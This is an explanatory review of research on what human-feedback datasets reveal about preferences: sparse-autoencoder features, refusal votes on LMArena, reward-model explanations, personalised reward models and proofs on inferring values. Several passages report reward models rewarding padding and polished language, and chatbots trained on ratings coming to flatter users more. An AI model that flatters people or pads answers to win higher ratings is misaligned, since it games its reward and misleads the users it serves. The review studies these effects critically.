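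Both designs can find only preferences that someone thought to list. A developer might list politeness and accuracy, but probably not unprompted mentions of sustainability.

### Discovering features with a sparse autoencoder

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, look for features without a list. They studied seven datasets:

- LMArena, where visitors to a website vote between chatbots' answers
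- Community Alignment and PRISM, which ask people from several countries to discuss values
- HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focus on helpfulness and safety
- Reddit comments ranked by upvotes
- the mixture of comparisons used to train the Tulu 3 models

They removed questions with a correct answer, such as maths and coding problems, because their method is unlikely to detect whether an answer is right.

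The method starts from the difference between two answers' embeddings, each a list of 1,536 numbers. Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, and emojis shifted it by (2, 1, 0) and a bulleted list by (0, 1, 2). If answer A has emojis and answer B has a list, the difference is (2, 1, 0) − (0, 1, 2) = (2, 0, −2). Anyone who knew the two shifts could describe this difference as "more emojis, less list".

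A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such shifts from examples. It turns each difference into 32 numbers, sets all but about four of them to zero, and rebuilds the difference from the rest. Because it has only about four numbers to use for a typical pair, it rebuilds the differences most accurately if each number stands for a feature that recurs in many pairs. A positive number means answer A has more of the feature, and a negative number means B does.

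Movva and colleagues then name the features. GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what separates the answers. A smaller model reads 300 other pairs and judges which answer fits the description better. If its judgements don't correlate significantly with the feature's values, the researchers drop the feature. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed. When the researchers used principal components instead of the autoencoder, only 4.9 passed, so the limit of four numbers per pair matters. Even with the autoencoder, the average correlation was only 0.33, so the names describe the features loosely. Movva and colleagues recommend reading examples before relying on a name.

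People's choices enter only at the last step. For each feature, a logistic regression estimates how the chance of winning changes with the feature when the difference in length stays the same:

P(A over B) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

Here σ is the S-shaped curve of the Bradley–Terry model, and β is the weight of interest. The table gives some of the results as percentage-point changes in the predicted chance of winning.

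| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Helps with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
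| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

The autoencoder doesn't use the choices, so its features also show which preferences a dataset could measure. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instructions for discussing their values. In PRISM, which took answers from 21 models, the answers differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. In Community Alignment, one model wrote all the answers and was told to express diverse values, so the answers differed in content, such as whether they discussed social justice. If both answers in every pair take the same view of tradition, no analysis of the choices can show how much people care about tradition. The job example had a similar problem when the better-paid job always had longer holidays too.

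### How much of the signal 32 features capture

Movva and colleagues use the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well the features together predict people's choices. The AUC is the probability that the model gives the first answer a higher chance of being chosen in a random pair where people chose it than in a random pair where they chose the second answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

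The table gives the figures for five of the datasets. The middle column is for a logistic regression on all 1,536 numbers in the embedding difference. The reward model is a language model with three billion parameters, fine-tuned on each dataset.

| Dataset | 32 features | Embedding difference | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
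| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

The last column shows a form of completeness, with guessing as the baseline and the reward model as a stand-in for the best achievable prediction. On average, the readable features achieve two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

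Making the features readable accounts for less than half of the missing third of the reward model's gain. The full embedding difference captures only 77% of that gain, so about 23 of the 33 missing percentage points are lost before the autoencoder is applied. The other ten are lost when the autoencoder cuts 1,536 numbers to 32.

Part of what the embeddings miss may be correctness, which depends on the question as well as the answer. More generally, the method uses the answers without the request. Movva and colleagues tested whether this matters by adding interaction terms between the request and the answers to the regression on embeddings. The average AUC rose only from 0.717 to 0.726. On HH-RLHF it rose from 0.647 to 0.674, closing about a fifth of the gap to the reward model. Many comparisons in that dataset concern harmful requests, where the right answer depends heavily on what the person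 asked.

A second check uses the explanations that some people in Community Alignment wrote for their choices, which the method itself never uses. A language model judged whether each of 5,000 explanations mentioned any of the four features on which the two answers differed most. It found a match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% when the four features were picked at random from those inactive for that pair.

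The match is encouraging. It shows that the features correspond to differences people notice, but it is weaker evidence that people acted on those differences, because anyone who describes the two answers accurately will tend to mention ways they differ, whether or not those differences decided the choice. The figure also doesn't test the direction of the weights, since the judge counted a match even if the person liked something that, according to the regression, people dislike.

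### Refusals on LMArena

The strongest preference on LMArena was against refusals. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature and found that one chatbot had typically declined a toxic request while the other had complied, often with sexual or violent content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. They also tended to vote against answers that avoided sexual content, and this preference stayed the same after the researchers removed every pair containing a refusal.

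A reward model trained on these votes learns to penalise safe answers. Such a model picked the right answer on 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, compared with 25% for random guessing. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature and retrained the model. Its accuracy rose to 46.2% on the safety questions and did not change significantly on the rest of the test.

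Reversing the same labels also changed LMArena's vote-based ranking of chatbots. Sixteen of 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112, enough to overtake Gemini 1.5 Pro.

This is good evidence that the feature identifies which comparisons cause the problem. It also shows why readable features are useful, since nobody could find those 1,000 pairs by looking at a reward model's score. But the corrected dataset now records what LMArena's voters wanted except where the researchers judged that the voters' preferences should not count. That may be the right policy for a chatbot used by the public, but it is a decision about whose values to follow, which cannot be derived from the data.

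### Correlates and causes

The weights describe which answers people chose, but Movva and colleagues say they "cannot be sure" that the features affect people's preferences. The weight against sustainability, for example, can mislead because people were probably rejecting irrelevant answers, which often mentioned sustainability in this dataset. In the examples, someone asks for outfit ideas for a formal event or for help building a website, and the losing answer turns to the environment instead. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the people in Community Alignment describe themselves as politically left or centre.

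A reward model can learn the association anyway. It might then give a lower score to an answer about sustainability even when the person had asked about that topic.

Length raises a similar problem. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated in PRISM. It compared answers to the same request, holding constant the chatbot that wrote each answer and 11 other measured features. Answers one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale, the largest effect of any feature. The same increase in lists and headings went with a score 1.93 points higher, and in refusals and disclaimers with a score 2.14 points lower.

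People may prefer longer answers for their length or for the information in them. They rated longer answers as more factual and informative, but the feature meant to measure information, a count of numbers and capitalised words, was almost unrelated to those ratings. If people want information and the analyst measures it badly, length will get some of the weight that belongs to information. A chatbot trained on the result could then score higher by padding its answers.

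### Checking which expert made the decision

Researchers can get closer to causes by studying the reward model itself, since they can change its parts or its input and see how the score changes. They call an explanation faithful if it identifies what actually drives the model's output.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, apply this to mixtures of experts that learn their experts from comparisons alone, without named ratings. Trained in the usual way, such a model spreads its weights almost evenly over experts that behave much alike, so the experts are hard to tell apart and name. The researchers added penalties that push the model to rely on few experts for each request, use all of them across the dataset, and make their judgements differ. On Reddit data, the penalties raised the share of requests most strongly assigned to an expert that came from a single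 subject area, such as cooking or fiction, from 61% to 85%. Accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2% on that data, and by one point, to 83.8%, on a larger collection of 700,000 comparisons.

The features from *What's in My Human Feedback?* predicted 60.4% of choices on the larger collection. This test is slightly unfair because the collection includes maths and programming, which Movva and colleagues exclude. On Reddit data, the features predicted 65.5% of choices.

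To name an expert, Wang, Mu and colleagues used the requests for which it received the largest weight. But that weight depends only on the request. It can show that an expert handles legal questions without showing which answers the expert favours. The same group later proposed a remedy called contribution contrast. As Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, define it, an expert's contribution to a comparison is

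contribution = weight for this request × (expert's score for answer A − expert's score for answer B)

An expert with a weight of 0.9 that scores two answers 0.1 apart contributes 0.09. Another with a weight of 0.1 that scores them 2 apart contributes 0.2, so it has more influence. Naming each expert by the answer pairs where its contribution is largest, whether positive or negative, gives descriptions such as "legal advice questions answered with statute citations and actionable steps", while the older method gives only the topic.

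The researchers compared three ways of choosing an expert's typical pairs, using the same model and Reddit data.

| Pairs chosen by | Expert and whole model prefer the same answer | Removing the expert changes the model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weight for the request | 77.9% | 8.3% |
| Difference between the expert's scores | 85.6% | 7.5% |
| Contribution | 93.4% | 7.9% |

Agreement improves a great deal, but it is partly built into the method, because an expert that contributes a lot to a total will usually agree with it. In a model trained without the penalties, the experts became nearly identical. Each agreed with the whole model 99.8% of the time, although removing one almost never made a difference.

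Removing an expert is the stronger test, because it checks whether the model's choices depend on that expert. On this test, contribution contrast does no better than the alternatives. For about 92% of the pairs that are supposed to typify an expert, the model would have made the same choice without it. The experts' names also aren't always distinct. On the 700,000 comparisons, three of the 20 experts have the same description, "exact adherence to output-format constraints".

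### Adding and removing a feature

A more direct test is to rewrite the answers. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) starts with two answers that a reward model has scored differently. A language model proposes a reason for the difference, such as "breaks the solution into ordered steps". Another language model then adds ordered steps to the lower-scoring answer and removes them from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the reason is right, the lower score should rise and the higher score should fall.

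The researchers trained the explainer on the results of such tests, rewarding reasons that succeeded in both directions. They then tested it on 300 new pairs, with three reasons per pair. The table gives success rates for one of the three reward models they studied.

| Source of the reasons | Adding works | Removing works | Both work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes from a preset list | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
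| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Explainer before training on test results | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
| Explainer after training on test results | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

The preset list did worst, which supports looking for features instead of choosing them in advance. GPT-4o's reasons read well, but nearly two thirds of them failed in at least one direction, which is a reason to be cautious about fluent explanations. Training on test results helped a lot, but just over half of the best explainer's reasons still failed. The rewriter may have caused some of these failures, since removing a list of steps can also make an answer shorter or less clear. These side effects could also make a wrong reason appear to succeed.

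He and colleagues used the explainer to look for undesirable habits in a reward model. They found six, including preferences for padding, polished language and repeating the user's details back to them. They added each habit to answers that people had rejected, left the preferred answers unchanged, and trained the reward model further on the new pairs. Its score on a test of such weaknesses rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain didn't depend on the explanations. The explanations mattered more on a second test of biases, where the score rose from 69.0 to 74.5 with the new pairs and to 70.1 with ordinary data.

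The list of habits also includes adding precise uncertainty ranges, which can make an answer seem more credible than it is. But many people would want these ranges when they are accurate. The rewriting test can show that a reward model responds to stated uncertainty, but someone still has to decide whether it should.

These experiments also explain the reward model, not the people whose choices trained it. A model may give higher scores for padding because people like padding, or because padded answers in its training data happened to be more informative. To find out which, researchers would have to show people the original and rewritten answers and see whether the rewriting changes their choices too.

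### Weights that depend on the request

The regressions in *What's in My Human Feedback?* give each feature one weight for a whole dataset. Suppose refusing is worth 2 points when a request is dangerous and −2 when it is harmless. If refusals of both kinds are equally common, the best single weight is zero, and a reader would conclude that people don't care about refusals. If most refusals are of harmless requests, the weight will be negative, and the model will also penalise refusals of dangerous requests.

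Real preferences shift with the setting. When Movva and colleagues measured the same features across datasets, flippant jokes raised an answer's chances of being chosen on Reddit and LMArena and lowered them on HH-RLHF. Different people contributed to each dataset, so the difference could reflect who was choosing as well as what they were discussing. Chen and colleagues found shifts within a single group of people. In PRISM conversations on controversial topics, the weight on answer length was 1.68 points higher, the penalty for refusals and disclaimers was 1.18 points smaller, and the weight on staying close to the wording of the request was 1.43 points lower. Answer length also counted for more when the request was long.

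It is harder to establish how much accuracy a model loses by using fixed weights. On the 700,000 comparisons, an ordinary mixture of experts predicted 84.8% of choices and a model with a single set of weights predicted 83.5%. However, both models use embeddings of the request and answer together, which can already represent a refusal of a dangerous request differently from a refusal of a harmless one. The small gap therefore doesn't show that fixed weights would be enough for readable features, which lack this information.

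Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, combined readable features with the full text. They gave ten language models four measurements of each answer: its length, its toxicity, whether it refused, and how similar it was to the request. On HH-RLHF, the AUC rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. Each measurement had only a weak effect alone, and Oprea and Bâra conclude that the measurements' interactions influence what the model learns. But the measurements could also interact with the text's embedding, so a reader still can't look up when a refusal counts in an answer's favour.

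A more readable design would let the weights vary with a few named kinds of request, much as Cousins and colleagues let the effect of one kidney-patient attribute depend on another. With ten kinds of request and 32 features, it would need 320 weights, few enough to estimate from the larger pooled datasets. A developer could then check the weight on refusal separately for requests such as how to hurt a neighbour and how to cook a steak.

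## Whether feedback data support a separate model for each person

The weights in a preference model can vary with the person as well as with the request. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. A chatbot trained on a single reward model can give everyone the more popular answer, which disappoints 49% of them. It could satisfy everyone if it adapted its answer to each person's preference.

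In the kidney studies, each person gave hundreds of answers about four or five attributes, and researchers fitted a separate model to each person. People who compare chatbot responses usually give far fewer answers. The median participant made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). An embedding may have 4,096 numbers, and a weighted sum of them can usually match any pattern of answers to 67 comparisons. Such a model can overfit, learning accidents of the recorded choices along with the person's preferences.

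### Shared directions and personal weights

Most personal reward models use a compromise based on the assumption that people differ in only a few ways. The model learns a few directions (weighted sums of the embedding's numbers) from everyone's choices. Each direction produces a score, and each person has their own weights for combining the scores. With eight directions, a person needs eight weights instead of 4,096.

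*LoRe* (low-rank reward modelling; Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses this design with personal weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For a new person, it keeps the directions fixed and fits only the weights.

Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a personal model's average error on the training data can be from its average error across the whole population. When many people take part, the bound is roughly proportional to the square root of

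(variation within people ÷ answers per person + variation between people) ÷ number of people

More answers from the same people shrink only the first term, so the bound never reaches zero without more people. For a fixed total number of answers, the bound is lowest when each answer comes from a different person. But an analyst can learn personal weights only from several answers by the same person. Barreto and colleagues also show that if everyone has the same preferences, a personal model cannot beat the best shared one and will generally need more data to match it.

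### Separating what people share from how they differ

LoRe's personal weights mix the preferences that most people share with those peculiar to one person. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separate the two. Person u's score for answer y to request x is

score = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δᵤ)

Here e(x, y) is the embedding, V holds the shared directions, w̄ holds the population's weights, and δᵤ is the person's deviation from those weights. Setting every δᵤ to zero leaves one model for the whole population, so comparing accuracy with and without the deviations shows how much they add.

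Suppose there are two directions, detail and warmth, and answer A scores 2 higher than answer B on detail and 1 lower on warmth. With population weights of 0.5 and 0.3, the difference in score is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a 67% chance of winning. A person who deviates from the population weights by −0.4 and 0.5 has weights of 0.1 and 0.8. For that person, the difference in score is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and A's chance falls to 35%.

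The choices do not determine the individual directions. For example, we could replace the detail direction with the sum of detail and warmth, and leave warmth unchanged. Answer A then scores 1 higher on the first direction and 1 lower on the second. Population weights of 0.5 and −0.2 again give a difference of 0.7, and personal weights of 0.1 and 0.7 again give −0.6. Every prediction is the same, but a reader of the new weights would think that the population dislikes warmth. The overlapping job tables had the same problem. Penalties on the size of the weights could favour one version, but Eldagla and colleagues penalise only the combined directions, Vw̄ and Vδᵤ, which are identical in all versions. They therefore interpret only the combined directions and the scores these produce.

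Even a direction fitted to many people's choices can be less stable than its scores. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 people into two halves and fitted a population direction to each. The cosine similarity of the two directions was only 0.37, where 1 would mean they were identical. But their scores on held-out pairs correlated at 0.92, and both directions predicted one half's choices almost equally well.

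### No gain from the personal terms

The main test used 200 people from Community Alignment, each with at least 50 pairs of answers in English. The median was 225 pairs per person, or about 75 choices, because each choice of one answer out of four gives three pairs.

| Model | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 0.995 | 0.61 |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | 0.725 | 0.67 |
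| Original reward model, without further training | – | 0.64 |

LoRe had largely memorised its training data. With eight directions, it has more than 34,000 numbers to fit, and there were only about 27,000 training pairs. Reward Basis Decomposition has about as many, but Eldagla and colleagues tuned its penalties to prevent memorisation. LoRe also has a penalty, which pulls its directions towards the original reward model, but they turned it off and describe this as the setting most favourable to LoRe. A strong penalty might have helped, since the original reward model predicted better than LoRe did. The comparison is therefore better evidence that regularisation (limiting how closely a model can fit its training data) helps than that one design is better than the other.

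Removing the personal terms from the new model changed its held-out accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The result was the same when Eldagla and colleagues removed the penalty on those terms, and when they looked only at the 37 people with at least 250 pairs. They also fitted deviations for 60 people whose choices were not used in training. The population direction alone correctly predicted 66.6% of these people's choices. Adapting it to each person reduced this to 65.4% with five pairs and 66.1% with fifty. The three-point gain over the original reward model therefore came entirely from the population direction.

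### The published figures for LoRe

Bose and colleagues had reported much better results. On PRISM, LoRe predicted 71.0% of choices, both for people in the training data and for new ones, while a single shared model predicted 62.5%. The researchers had fewer than four training examples per person.

Eldagla and colleagues found a bug in the code released with LoRe. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, which put brackets and quotation marks around the text. A model could therefore identify the chosen answer by punctuation alone. Fixing the bug lowered held-out accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model. They cite private correspondence with LoRe's creators indicating that the bug affected the published figures. The size of the effect is unclear, because the published accuracy was 71%, far below 98%.

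Bose and colleagues also reported gains over a shared model on summaries of Reddit posts (66.5% against 63.7%) and on artificial users with very diverse tastes (93.8% against 86.4%). Eldagla and colleagues did not repeat these two experiments.

### Could the method have missed real differences?

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether their method can find personal preferences by planting them in data. They first created 60 artificial people with different tastes, who all judged the same pool of answers. A single shared direction predicted 52% of their choices, while directions fitted to each person predicted 91%. In a second test, they used PRISM's real embeddings and planted a preference in half the people and its opposite in the other half. With 15 pairs per person, accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preference to 83% with it.

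So the null result is not a simple failure of the method, but the planted preferences were strong. In the second test, the weaker of the two signals that Eldagla and colleagues report was half as large as the whole difference between a typical pair of embeddings. If such differences were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the typical difference along any one dimension would be about 1/64 of the total, and the planted signal would be about 30 times larger than that. In the first test, the artificial people made no mistakes, and the researchers left out nearly tied pairs. They acknowledge that real preferences could be weaker, or that the embeddings could encode them in some other way.

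The personal terms may have added nothing on PRISM partly because its answers differ too little in the values they express. In a survey by Zhang and colleagues, 15,000 people in five countries varied widely in whether they chose answers with traditional or secular values. (Some of this spread must be noise, because each person answered only 20 questions.) Chatbots' usual answers to the same questions varied much less. Zhang and colleagues then had a language model relabel PRISM's choices, always picking the more traditional answer, and trained chatbots on the result. The chatbots hardly changed, because too few of PRISM's choices are between a more traditional answer and a more secular one. Community Alignment's answers do differ in the values they express, yet the personal terms added nothing there either.

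### One personal weight that helped

Movva and colleagues did improve predictions on Community Alignment, using the readable features they had found with a sparse autoencoder. They first estimated how much the weight on each feature varies from person to person. The weight on writing in paragraphs instead of lists varied most, with an average of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42. The next largest standard deviation was 0.22. Someone one standard deviation above the average has a weight of 0.05, which means they slightly prefer paragraphs. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of people prefer paragraphs.

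They then fitted a shared model to the less active half of the participants. For each of the others, they adjusted only the weight on paragraphs, using up to 16 of the person's conversations. The adjusted weight starts at the shared value and moves only as far as the person's choices justify. This raised the AUC on the person's remaining conversations by up to 1.1%. When they used only a few conversations, choosing those in which the answers differed most in format helped.

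### Modelling communities instead of people

Pooling the choices of similar people is another way to get enough data. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) predicts which of two comments a Reddit community will vote for, using up to 100,000 pairs from each community. Its 19 attributes include humour, politeness and values such as tradition and security. For each attribute, a large language model rewrites comments to have more or less of it, and a small model learns to tell the versions apart. Another network sets the weight of each attribute in a given context.

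Across 45 communities, PrefPalette predicted 84.9% of votes correctly, compared with 83.7% for a similar model without the attributes. Li and colleagues emphasise a 46.6% improvement over GPT-4o, which scored 57.9%, but they had not trained GPT-4o on the communities' votes. PrefPalette's accuracy fell to 69.3% on votes from a later period.

The attribute weights look plausible. For example, length matters most in a forum for historians' answers, and sarcasm matters most in one for stories about malicious compliance. However, the weights are always positive, so they don't show whether a community likes or dislikes an attribute. They also describe a step that the finished model doesn't need, because training switches the attributes off more and more often until the model can predict without them.

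### Why the results differ

| | Eldagla and colleagues | Movva and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets separate weights | 200 people | The more active half of participants | 45 communities |
| What the weights apply to | 1 to 20 unnamed directions | One named feature | 19 named attributes |
| Data for each | Median of 225 pairs | Up to 16 conversations | Up to 100,000 pairs |
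| Baseline | Same model without personal terms | Shared model fitted to other people | Similar model without attributes |
| Gain | About zero (accuracy) | Up to 1.1% (AUC) | 1.2 points (accuracy) |

The PrefPalette result doesn't conflict with the null result, because a community can supply hundreds of times as much data as one person. PrefPalette's comparison with its baseline also tests whether attributes help, not whether people within a community need separate models.

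The other two results are harder to reconcile, since both come from Community Alignment. One likely reason they differ is that the methods estimate different numbers of weights for each person, and every extra weight adds some error. Movva and colleagues estimate just one, chosen because people differ on it most. They say that Community Alignment has too little data per person to estimate many at once.

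The baselines may matter too. Movva and colleagues fitted their shared model to less active participants and tested personal weights on more active ones. If active participants as a group dislike paragraphs less, adjusting each person's weight would improve predictions even if everyone in the group had the same preferences. Eldagla and colleagues drew all their participants from one group, so their personal terms did not have to correct for a difference of this kind. Giving all the active participants the same adjusted weight would show how much of the gain comes from differences between individuals.

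The measures also differ. Accuracy changes only when a model switches its predicted answer. The AUC can also rise when the model becomes less confident about its mistakes, so a small personal adjustment may improve the AUC without changing accuracy.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people directly in *PRISM-X* and also found a small benefit. They invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. The researchers had trained one chatbot on everyone's PRISM choices and another on the same choices with an embedding for each participant, built from shared components and personal weights. People picked the personal chatbot's first answer 31.8% of the time and the pooled chatbot's 28.5%. After longer conversations, they rated the personal one 1.46 points higher on a 100-point scale, but their rankings of the two did not differ reliably.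 The pooled chatbot scored 4.33 points higher than the original model, so about three quarters of the personal chatbot's total improvement came without personalization.

### Personalising only harmless attributes

Predicting a person's choices more accurately isn't always good for that person. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, both kinds of training made the chatbots flatter people more and act more like a friend. People rated conversations higher when they contained more of these behaviors, even after the researchers accounted for length. A model fitted to one person's ratings could learn how much flattery that person rewards. Li and colleagues warn that detailed preference models could also reinforce echo chambers or help someone manipulate users.

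Movva and colleagues therefore suggest personalising only features that pose little risk, such as the choice between paragraphs and lists, and giving everyone the same weights on political or value-laden ones. With named features, a developer can do this by fixing personal deviations on all other features at zero. LoRe and Reward Basis Decomposition have no flattery weight to fix, because any direction may mix flattery with other things and the choices don't determine the directions.

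This policy disadvantages people with unusual values. After formatting, people differed most on features such as an emphasis on sustainability and a preference for cultural or spiritual reflections over practical details. Weights on both varied with people's politics, so a cautious developer would use the same weights for everyone. But Zhang and colleagues give the example of people who tell a chatbot they are struggling with a loss, where some want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one. With a shared weight, both groups get the reply that most people prefer.

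A developer could instead ask people about such preferences openly. A person who wants religious comfort could then ask for it, without the chatbot inferring their faith from which answers they chose. Kirk and colleagues' participants rated methods that learn from explicit judgements or stated preferences at 74 out of 100 for acceptability, and methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological traits at 53.

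## Proofs about what choices cannot reveal and what incomplete models can cause

A system that only predicts someone's choices will predict their mistakes too. To act on the person's behalf, it also has to distinguish those mistakes from choices that reflect what the person values. Several proofs show that behaviour alone is not enough to make this distinction. Others show that a system can do harm by pursuing a utility function that is incomplete or slightly wrong. How much these results matter for real models depends on the assumptions behind the proofs.

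### Values and planners

The aim of inverse reinforcement learning is to infer what someone wants from a series of their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those numbers into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and lapses.

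Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the analyst already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help. Even then, any reward function fits any behaviour under some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward function and simply produce that behaviour.

Suppose a person always takes cake instead of salad. The table shows three explanations for this choice that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. An analyst could give the same kinds of explanation for any behaviour without learning anything about the person.

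| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Nothing in particular |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | To avoid cake |

A more familiar explanation is temptation. Perhaps the person values salad at 0.6 and cake at 0.4, but seeing the cake adds 0.3 to its appeal, so they take it.

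Watching the person in other situations doesn't show which explanation is right. Suppose they choose salad when they order lunch a day ahead. Temptation can explain this, because the cake is out of sight, but so can a greedy planner with a reward of 1 for cake at the counter and 1 for salad when ordering ahead. An assistant that hid the cake would help the person if they were tempted, but would keep them from getting what they want if they were greedy.

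The possible loss is large. If rewards range from −1 to 1, a wrong choice between cake and salad can lose 2. An assistant that knows nothing about the rewards can limit the expected loss to 1 by flipping a coin, but it cannot guarantee a smaller expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible.

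### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

When several explanations fit equally well, analysts usually choose the simplest. Herin and colleagues do this by penalising interactions. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

A program that describes a planner and a reward function can produce the behaviour with one more line that runs the planner on the reward function. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The degenerate explanations are hardly any longer than that program. The one with the indifferent planner, for example, adds only an instruction to ignore rewards and a reward of zero for everything.

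A sensible explanation probably has to contain more, because it also specifies which choices are mistakes and how serious they are. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values would have to separate the effect of every such bias from what the person really thinks the goods are worth. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

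These are reasons to expect a sensible explanation to be longer, but Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture. Even a small difference in length would matter. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's starting probability, so an explanation that is 50 bits longer starts out about a quadrillion times less likely. No observation can offset this, because all the explanations fit the behaviour perfectly.

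Even if a sensible explanation were the shortest, its exact opposite would be almost as short. The opposite explanation reverses the sign of every reward and has the planner reverse the signs back before it does anything else. The canteen customer then values salad at −0.6 and cake at −0.4. The planner turns these into 0.6 and 0.4, adds the temptation, and chooses the cake as before. This explanation is longer by little more than two minus signs, but an assistant that relied on it would work against the person in everything.

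These results depend on the programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, the sensible explanation could be a single character and every other explanation extremely long. The lengths of programs in two languages differ by at most the length of a translator between them, but a translator can be arbitrarily long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove their result for languages in which a few basic operations, such as changing a sign or picking the largest number, take little code, as they do in ordinary languages. Choosing a language that makes the right explanation short would require already knowing that explanation.

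Other measures of simplicity don't reliably rule out the degenerate explanations either. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, because that planner only has to reproduce the behaviour. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each degenerate explanation makes one of the two trivial. Requiring both to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but an analyst could still meet that requirement by using the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

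### Assumptions that separate values from mistakes

People infer what others want all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone, about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few modest ones would let a machine infer the rest from data.

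Preference models already make such assumptions. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people choose what they value more often than not. This excludes the indifferent and anti-greedy planners but not the greedy one, under which a person wants whatever they usually choose. A model fitted to choices made at the counter would represent the canteen customer as valuing cake, which would be wrong if they chose it out of temptation.

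Looking inside the decision process could help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to stay in. She may want to win and expect to, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose. The two motives give exactly opposite rewards for the same action. If her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in when it is above one half, she wants to win. If it estimates the chance from how confidently Bob behaves and stays in when it is below one half, she wants him to win. But this works only if an analyst can tell what each part of the procedure represents, which is much harder for a brain than for a program with named variables.

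Later researchers tried to learn the planner or to assume a better one. Shah and colleagues (2019) learned the planner and the reward function in separate steps, but Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this approach met serious practical difficulties. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that irrational behaviour sometimes makes rewards easier to infer, provided the analyst knows the kind of irrationality. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality, under which people take better actions more often, harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted agent heads for a nearby reward because it cannot see a larger one further off. An analyst who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward must be worth almost as much as the larger one.

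*Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) draws on cognitive science to assume that people have stable utilities but perceive them imprecisely, and so also compare options attribute by attribute. If 70% of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London, both with free coffee, adding a London trip without coffee might raise the share choosing London with coffee to 40%. The Bradley–Terry model can't explain this increase, because it only allows a new option to take choices away from the others. The paper's model can explain it, because London with coffee is clearly better than London without, which is evidence that it is a good option.

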